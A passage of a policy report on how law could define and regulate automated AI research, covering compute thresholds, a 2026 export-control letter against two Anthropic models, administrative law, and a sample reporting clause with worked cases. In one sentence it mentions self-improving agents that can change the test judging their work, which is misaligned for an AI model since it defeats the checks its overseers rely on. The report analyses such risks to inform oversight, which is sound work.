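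However, the bill already protects small companies through its financial tests. If officials lowered only the compute threshold, to 10^25, a startup that had spent $40 million on AI would still avoid the main duties because the bill requires $1 billion. Those duties would instead apply to wealthy companies that train efficiently, which are among the best placed to automate their research. Congress could therefore let officials raise or lower the compute threshold, with a floor in the statute, and keep the one-way rule for revenue and spending.

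### Formulas and expiry dates

US merger law has a threshold that is adjusted every year by formula. Companies must notify the government before large mergers, and in 2000 Congress set the basic threshold at $50 million. Each year the Federal Trade Commission adjusts it for the growth of the national economy, and the new figure takes effect 30 days after publication. By 2025 it had reached $126.4 million. The adjustment causes little argument because government statisticians measure the economy for other purposes and have no stake in who must report a merger.

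A formula for updating a training-compute threshold would need an equally trusted index of algorithmic efficiency, and nobody publishes one. If one index showed efficiency growing sixfold a year and another showed threefold, the first would produce a threshold one-eighth as high after three years. Companies would argue about the index instead of the threshold, and they hold much of the data needed to build one.

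An expiry date can fail to make legislators reconsider a law, as happened with US export controls. The Export Administration Act of 1979, the main statute behind the computer controls, expired in 1994. Congress revived it for less than a year in 2000 and did not replace it until 2018. In the meantime, successive presidents kept the regulations in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing the declaration every year, so the expiry date gave the president more control over the rules.

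In the EU, the Commission's power to issue delegated acts lasts five years and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*. This is a safer default because the power survives if legislators are busy or deadlocked. A firm expiry date is better suited to an emergency restriction on one model, because officials who still think the model is dangerous can be expected to return and explain why.

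### Naming the model

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of systems' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing.

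Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on general sale, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for a limited group of users. The requirement covered foreign nationals both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned off both models for every customer that evening.

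Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company confidentially that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. Officials had often used such letters for chip sales to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

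The letter cited two legal authorities. One is a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The order, however, applied to foreigners from every country, and Commerce did not identify any military-intelligence use. The other is a section of the 2018 export control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. The bureau had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and stated in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not release it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members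 thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce could reply that a foreign competitor can distill a model from its answers, so access eventually gives away the technology. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the bureau excludes object code from its rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code.

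The facts were also in dispute. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It also said the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

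On June 23, Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court. A week later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the license requirement, ending restrictions that had lasted 18 days. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the option to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

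Commerce avoided most of the drafting problems of a general definition by naming two models. Anthropic could not redesign its models to fall below a numerical threshold, and nobody had to decide what "frontier" meant. But other developers learned nothing about which model features would prompt a similar letter.

The order also would have done little to limit automated research. It restricted who could use the models, not what they could do with them, so Anthropic's American employees could have kept using Mythos 5 to design its successor. Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing of four risks, including "automated R&D that could accelerate these other risks", as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Naming models would address that risk only if officials could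 restrict how a developer uses them internally.

### What American law allows

Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed regulation, invite comments and respond to the important ones before they make it final. This notice-and-comment process often takes a year or more, and the FRONTIER Act would require it for every regulation under the Act. Congress exempted export controls from this process and from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review, which companies normally rely on to challenge an agency. Commerce could therefore act against Anthropic in a day, and Anthropic would have had fewer grounds to sue.

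Officials who write regulations also have less freedom to interpret the statute than they once had. For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The FRONTIER Act, for example, does not define "loss of control". If Commerce decided that the phrase covered any agent that ignored an instruction, a developer could challenge that reading in court, and the judge could reject it even if it was reasonable.

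Congress can still expressly give an agency the job of defining a term. A court then checks whether the agency stayed within its authority and acted reasonably. The FRONTIER Act delegates "substantial modification" this way and directs officials to write criteria within 180 days. A drafter who expects a term to need updating should also delegate it expressly, because a court may reject an agency's new interpretation of a term that the statute merely leaves undefined.

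The nondelegation doctrine limits how much of its power Congress can hand over to officials. A statute has to give them an "intelligible principle" to follow, a requirement that is easy to meet in practice. The Supreme Court last struck down statutes on this ground in 1935, and it rejected another challenge in 2025. The FRONTIER Act's instruction to cover developers that present catastrophic risk would probably meet the requirement, although some justices want a stricter test.

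The closest precedent for naming dangerous systems is *Touby v. United States* (1991), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that let the attorney general ban a newly invented drug for a year, with a possible six-month extension. The attorney general had to find that the ban was necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, consider listed factors such as the pattern of abuse, and publish notice 30 days in advance. Congress could probably give officials a similar power over named AI models. In June 2026, Commerce had no comparable list of factors to apply to Fable 5, and the letter set no end date.

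Under the vagueness doctrine, a criminal law must be clear to ordinary people and give police and prosecutors enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had no reliable way to decide how much risk a type of crime involved. A criminal ban on AI research that creates a "reasonable risk" (the phrase in Latta's amendment) of disaster could fail for the same reason. Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses, because businesses can consult lawyers or ask the regulator what a rule means.

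A secret threshold would give developers no warning, whereas a published number such as 10^26 is not vague. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that classified tests limit how much developers can see of the threshold in the June 2 executive order. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that in September the government still had not published the testing framework it finished in August. This secrecy is tolerable while the program is voluntary. If Congress later attached prison terms to the same threshold, a defendant could argue that nobody outside the government knew what the law prohibited.

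Naming a model solves part of this problem by telling the developer which model the order covers, but it does not make clear what conduct is prohibited. It was uncertain whether answering a foreign customer's question was an export, and a willful violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. A cautious company would stop serving everyone, as Anthropic did.

### Speed and misuse

METR's time horizon for software tasks doubles every three and a half to seven months, depending on the estimate. This growth gives a rough idea of how far AI advances while officials wait. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow at each rate during the delays set by law. The figures do not mean that a compute threshold should change by the same factor.

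| Method | Example | Delay set by law | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials name a model | Commerce letter, June 2026 | None | None | None |
| President revises a number | 1998 defense act, from October 2000 | 60 days after the report | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Agency revises a number, subject to veto | EU delegated act | 3 to 6 months for objections | 1.3 to 1.8 times | 1.8 to 3.3 times |
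| Agency raises a number | FRONTIER Act | 180 days after the final regulation | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Legislature acts on advice | SB 53 | Up to a year between recommendations | 3.3 times | 11 times |

The real delays would be longer. If notice and comment took a year, a new FRONTIER Act threshold would take effect about 18 months after officials proposed it. By then, the time horizon would have grown 6-fold at the slower rate or 35-fold at the faster one. Officials might also wait up to two years for the next scheduled review before proposing anything. An agency that follows ordinary procedure cannot keep a numerical threshold current when the time horizon grows this fast.

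Letters like the one to Anthropic are fast enough, but they are the easiest method to abuse. In February the Department of War labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was fighting that decision in court when the export letter arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that the government reviewed Fable 5 before its release, then had it disabled within 24 hours of a complaint from another company.

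This does not prove that the order was political. A tester had found a real weakness in Fable's safeguards, though its seriousness was disputed, and Commerce lifted the restrictions in less than three weeks. That month the government also asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so Anthropic was not its only target. But Commerce had published neither a standard nor its evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether the order was justified or vindictive.

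Slower methods are vulnerable to capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Those companies have the strongest reasons to lobby and much of the information officials need. The Commerce Department, for example, based its 190,000 MTOPS limit on an industry claim it had not checked. The FRONTIER Act's one-way power would increase this risk, because companies could lobby for a looser threshold while nobody could petition the agency for a tighter one. The two-year reviews would at least require officials to publish their reasons, which critics could challenge.

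How quickly an agency should be able to change the definition depends on what the change triggers. If the agency wrongly extends a reporting duty to a company, the company loses some staff time, so the agency should be able to act within weeks and correct mistakes later. Shutting down a model by mistake can cut off hundreds of millions of people, as Anthropic said the June order did. When officials order a shutdown, they should have to apply published criteria, give the company their evidence, and defend the order before a judge within days.

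Officials also need milder options. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government had no proportionate remedies in June. For automated research, officials might issue a 60-day order requiring a company to have a person approve every training run its agents start while officials investigate. Meanwhile, the company could keep selling its models and doing most of its research. To make the restriction permanent or apply it to other developers, officials would have to go through notice and comment.

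## What would a definition that is testable, hard to evade and durable look like?

Some AI researchers doubt that anyone can write a good legal threshold for automated research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a forecaster at a nonprofit as saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. A test score is concrete, but a model might pass the test without speeding up research, or fail it and still speed up research. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to what people fear, but nobody knows how to measure it.

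The researchers invited 182 people, but only 25 agreed to interviews, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes and took place in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The researchers found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. One author coded the transcripts alone, using Claude to classify participants' positions on the main questions. According to the abstract, 20 participants saw automated research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but Bodkin and colleagues count 14 from a chart in the same study. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the arguments researchers make than of how many researchers accept each one.

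Participants were split on red lines, and even supporters saw problems. A researcher at a frontier company called verification "a nightmare". Another participant worried that a red line would block useful work if it came too early and be useless if it came too late. A third expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Five participants clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, and often brought up transparency before the interviewer did.

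### How far the objection goes

The objection is strong against capability scores. In Burtsev's model, improvement can become self-sustaining at any level of intelligence. The same AI system might pass that point at a company that uses new results within weeks but not at one that takes a year. If so, a capability threshold would be a poor proxy for the risk, even with a perfect test.

However, a vague threshold can also stop matching the risk, because the company or official who interprets it can change its meaning without changing the text. When a published number stops matching the risk, outsiders can see the gap and ask for a correction.

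The study's participants were also told that crossing a red line should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments. Much of what they said about timing and hindsight concerns the consequences of responding wrongly. One participant wanted "mandatory reporting and monitoring" instead. That would still require defining who reports and what they report, but mistakes in the definition would do less damage.

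Bodkin and colleagues quote the forecaster's objection and try to get around it by measuring something closer to the danger. Their comprehension audits test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. This test is concrete and directly related to losing oversight, but it would not detect a company that understood its work and was advancing dangerously fast. They also point out that proposals to track automation rarely specify what value of a metric is too high.

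### Thresholds with a planned response

IFP proposes defining "pacing" through if-then thresholds. Government and industry would specify in advance which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company exceeded a threshold, it would have incentives to move chips and staff from those activities to safety research, public resilience or wider use of existing AI.

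One attraction is political. People who expect explosive progress and people who expect none can agree on the same threshold, because the second group doesn't think anyone will reach it. IFP does not propose specific numbers, but it gives four illustrations of what a threshold could measure:

- **Pace:** how much successive models improve over time on benchmarks they have not saturated.
- **Cyber:** an AI system develops an efficient attack on a major encryption system, such as RSA or AES.
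- **Biology:** someone uses AI to design and make an effective biological weapon with less than a set investment in commercially available equipment.
- **Misalignment:** a company's internal tests find a problem, or incidents cause a set amount of harm within a given period.

The cyber threshold is the easiest to check, since cryptographers can run the attack, but a law would have to specify whether breaking an obsolete key length counts. The biological threshold would be triggered too late if officials wait for somebody to make the weapon. Neither measures how much research AI does. A company could cross both with human researchers, or automate all its research without crossing either. That may be acceptable to a government that cares mainly about the resulting capabilities, but the thresholds would not reveal a loss of oversight.

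IFP wants CAISI to develop guidelines that include thresholds, required levels of human oversight and plans for moving resources. It does not think the current level of automation justifies carrying out those plans, but it sees most of the value in having them ready.

### Naming the research

A treaty could avoid measuring automation by restricting the research itself, whether people or AI systems do it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide limit on computing. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a more detailed treaty that also restricts research. The institute is a nonprofit that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence.

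Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. They did not think compute limits would hold alone, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. One invention, the transformer design used in today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving by itself. The draft therefore also restricts four kinds of research:

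- training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or sharply reduce the computing it needs
- training methods that would work outside monitored data centers or evade the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would classify each restricted activity as either "controlled" (permitted under monitoring) or "prohibited". It would also answer researchers' questions and revise the categories. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted if it didn't advance general abilities.

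Inspectors could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations. They could also allow only approved methods in monitored training runs, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research. Checking the methods is a good test because inspectors can examine the training run and don't have to rely on what people say they intended.

The boundary around applications is weaker. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer mainly as a way to translate text, so an official applying the draft might have classified their work as a translation application. Banning publication would also raise a constitutional problem similar to the one in the encryption cases. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, but note that US courts have never settled whether that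 rule is constitutional.

The draft also assumed that AI systems could not yet do much to advance research themselves. Scher and colleagues warned that once they could, the agreement would also have to control how people run existing models, which is harder to monitor than training new ones. Anthropic's 2026 figures on how much of its research Claude leads make the draft's assumption hard to maintain.

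### Reporting first, or paying afterwards

Congress could collect evidence before it chooses a threshold. Nobody knows yet which metric best predicts trouble, and a few years of comparable figures from several companies would help to show it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, supports a congressional inquiry. Its proposal, *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, calls for a committee drawn from both chambers to deal with the dangers of automated AI research. But such a committee can also become a substitute for a decision. The joint select committee that Congress created in 2011 to reduce the deficit disbanded without agreeing on a plan.

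Reporting also needs some definition from the start. IFP quotes the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026. The bill would require a company to report an internal model if, "when unprompted", the model has shown that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. A company normally prompts its agents to do research, so the condition could exclude most of the activity the bill describes. Deleting "when unprompted" would fix that, but the bill would still need to define "materially".

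IFP would have Congress require companies to provide information about risk management and incidents, but let them choose whether to publish metrics on automation. It considers the commercial sensitivity of these metrics manageable. Voluntary figures are better than none, but companies can easily stop publishing them, and they are hard to compare. Confidential reporting to the government would address much of the commercial concern while keeping the figures comparable.

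Liability doesn't require a technical definition, because a court can order a company to pay for injuries caused by its carelessness whether or not AI did the research. Thierer, a policy analyst, argued in testimony to Congress that product-defect law, common-law remedies and consumer protection already apply to AI. The Center for American Progress, which favors more regulation than Thierer does, made a similar point in 2023, quoting Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

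For automated research, though, liability would often come too late. A victim would have to trace an injury back to a flaw that an internal agent had introduced, and a capability that merely arrives early may injure nobody in particular. A company also can't pay more than it has. Suppose a firm with $20 billion in assets takes a 1 percent risk of a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the most it can expect to pay is:

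0.01 × $20 billion = $0.2 billion

Its incentive to take care would be far too small. Reporting would make liability work better in ordinary cases by creating records that a victim could use in court.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration written for this report. It does not come from any bill or published proposal, and its numbers are starting points for debate.

> **1. Coverage.** This section applies to any organization that used at least 10^25 operations for AI research in the past 12 months. The total includes training, experiments and running AI systems for research, on all machines owned or rented by the organization, its affiliates or contractors acting for it.
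>
> **2. Activity.** An organization automates AI research when it uses AI systems to choose, design, run or interpret experiments, or to produce code, data or methods, that could improve how anyone builds, trains or tests general-purpose AI. Adapting a model to a particular application does not count, unless the application is software development or AI research.
>
> **3. Trigger.** An organization that automates AI research must report to CAISI within 30 days after any two of the four signs in the schedule are present. It must state which signs are present, explain how it measured them and give an outside evaluator access to the records.
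>
> **4. Schedule.** After publishing its reasons and inviting comments, CAISI may change the coverage figure or the figures in the schedule, or replace a test. It may not set the coverage figure below 10^24.

| Sign | Starting figure in the schedule |
|---|---|
| Capability | An AI system the organization uses designs experiments at least as efficiently as recruited experts |
| Use | AI leads at least 25 percent of research tasks, weighted by the hours they would take a person |
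| Speed | The organization's models improve at least 1.5 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 |
| Oversight | At least half of the changes that agents make get no proper human review, based on a timed trial |

The coverage test is easy to apply because most organizations know roughly how many chips they use. An H100 running at 40 percent of its full speed on 16-bit numbers performs about 1.25 × 10^22 operations a year, so about 800 H100s running at that rate would reach the limit in a year. The test applies whether or not an organization releases its models, which matters because half of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected labs to keep research-capable models internal.

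The activity description is deliberately broad, and every leading developer already meets it, so the trigger determines which of them must report. The trigger requires only two signs, which makes a dispute about one number matter less. On figures published in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic would have to report, because its 26 percent for use and METR's 1.9 for speed both exceed the thresholds in the schedule. If Anthropic's lawyers preferred METR's alternative estimate of 1.4, the company would no longer meet the speed sign. But in the best available test, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments more efficiently than experts, so the company would still meet two signs.

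### Five cases

The chip counts below assume H100s running all year at 40 percent of full speed.

| Case | Research computing | Signs present | Result | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up tuning models automatically | 300 chips, 3.7 × 10^24 | Capability, use, oversight | Not covered | Yes |
| University group | 100 chips, 1.2 × 10^24 | Capability | Not covered | Usually |
| Safety nonprofit using AI researchers | 1,000 chips, 1.2 × 10^25 | Capability, use | Must report | Probably not |
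| Leading lab with nominal review | 50,000 chips, 6.2 × 10^26 | Capability, oversight | Must report | Yes |
| Company training a cheap model on a stronger one's outputs | 250 chips, 3.1 × 10^24 | Capability, use | Not covered | No |

The start-up's agents adjust a downloaded model for each customer, such as an insurer that wants to sort claims. Nobody reviews most of the changes. The company has three of the four signs, but its work is too small to affect the frontier and it only adapts models to particular applications. If it grew past 800 chips, the exclusion for adapting models would still protect it. A start-up of the same size selling a coding assistant would have to report. The exclusion could cover coding products too, but every leading lab sells one and would claim the exclusion for the models that do its research.

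The university group would normally have nothing worth reporting, but occasionally a small group finds a method as important as the transformer, and the clause would not cover it. Congress could close this gap by covering research by subject, as Scher and colleagues propose. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while leading AI conferences draw an estimated 70,000 people. Under their approach, regulators would have to deal with many more researchers, most of them harmless, and the law would come closer to licensing speech. Leaving the gap open seems better, because if a leading lab adopts the group's method and its models start to improve much faster, the speed sign should detect that.

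The safety nonprofit studies how to detect deception in AI systems, using agents that run on a public model. It has to report partly because anyone who rents a sufficiently good model has the capability sign. As public models improve, nearly every covered organization will have that sign, so in practice one more will be enough to trigger reporting. CAISI could count only systems that an organization developed itself. The nonprofit would then not have to report, but neither would a large company that automated its research with a competitor's model.

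Exempting safety research would be worse. IFP says a rule allowing reinforcement learning only to improve alignment "may be impossible to verify in principle". *ReSI* (2026), a method for improving AI safety automatically, suggests a narrower distinction. Its system accepts an update only if it passes a fixed test, whereas open-ended self-improvement can also change the test. A law could exempt agents that cannot change how their work is judged, but this would also exempt a good deal of capability research, because agents that make training cheaper can work toward a fixed speed target too. The simplest remedy is probably to let small nonprofits file a short form.

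As in the earlier example, people at the leading lab approve every change but have time to review only 12 percent properly, so the oversight sign is present. This case is close to current practice. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who said the company was approaching a stage where Claude starts most of the agents and people step in only for exceptions.

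The lab could still try to evade the definition by hiring enough reviewers to check 51 percent of changes and reporting that AI led 24 percent of its research. Only the capability sign would then remain. An evaluator who regraded 100 tasks couldn't reliably tell 24 percent from 25. The clause could count a sign as present whenever the threshold falls within the evaluator's margin of error, but a company whose true share was 18 percent would then be counted as showing the sign about half the time.

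The last company buys 10 trillion tokens of text from a stronger model and trains a small model on them. It then uses the small model for research. The clause misses it because the company that owns the stronger model did most of the computing. CAISI could lower the coverage figure to 3 × 10^24, which would bring this company in along with any organization that has about 240 chips doing AI research. Alternatively, Congress could count the computing behind purchased text. The buyer wouldn't know the size of the seller's model, so the law would need a fixed rate, such as the 2 × 10^12 operations per token of a model with a trillion parameters:

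10^13 × (2 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^25

This would cover the company, but it would also overstate the computing a hundredfold for anyone who bought text from a model with 10 billion parameters. For a reporting duty, this is still a better fix than lowering the limit for everyone.

### Matching precision to the penalty

These errors are tolerable mainly because the clause requires only a report. Suppose it covers 20 organizations, of which five have automated research to a dangerous degree. Suppose also that each sign gives the wrong answer 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a harmless organization shows at least two signs by mistake is:

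1 − 0.8^4 − 4 × 0.2 × 0.8^3 ≈ 0.18

The table gives the expected number of mistakes for each version of the trigger, assuming that an unnecessary report costs $1 million and an unnecessary halt to research costs $1 billion.

| Signs required | Harmless organizations caught, of 15 | Dangerous ones missed, of 5 | Cost of unnecessary reports | Cost of unnecessary halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 8.9 | 0.01 | $8.9 million | $8.9 billion |
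| Any two | 2.7 | 0.1 | $2.7 million | $2.7 billion |
| Any three | 0.4 | 0.9 | $0.4 million | $0.4 billion |
| All four | 0.02 | 3.0 | $0.02 million | $0.02 billion |

For a reporting duty, requiring two signs is sensible, because the law would waste only a few million dollars and rarely miss a dangerous organization. If the same trigger halted research, it would waste billions, and lawmakers would have reason to require three signs, though the law would then miss nearly one in five dangerous organizations. The signs are not independent, because a company that falsified its logs could hide both use and lack of oversight, so combining them would help less than the table indicates.

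A criminal offence needs more precision than any of these versions offers. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant had crossed the threshold, which would be hard when METR's 95 percent range for Anthropic's speed ran from 1.5 to 2.8. An engineer might not know which signs were present until an evaluator had finished the assessment. Lying in a report or destroying the logs behind it is much easier to define and prove.

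A ban could also come in stages. Companies covered by the loose definition would give their records to officials. The officials could examine them and, if necessary, order a company to stop a specific activity, such as letting agents start training runs without a person's approval. Prosecutors could then charge a knowing violation of the order without having to prove what counts as automated AI research.
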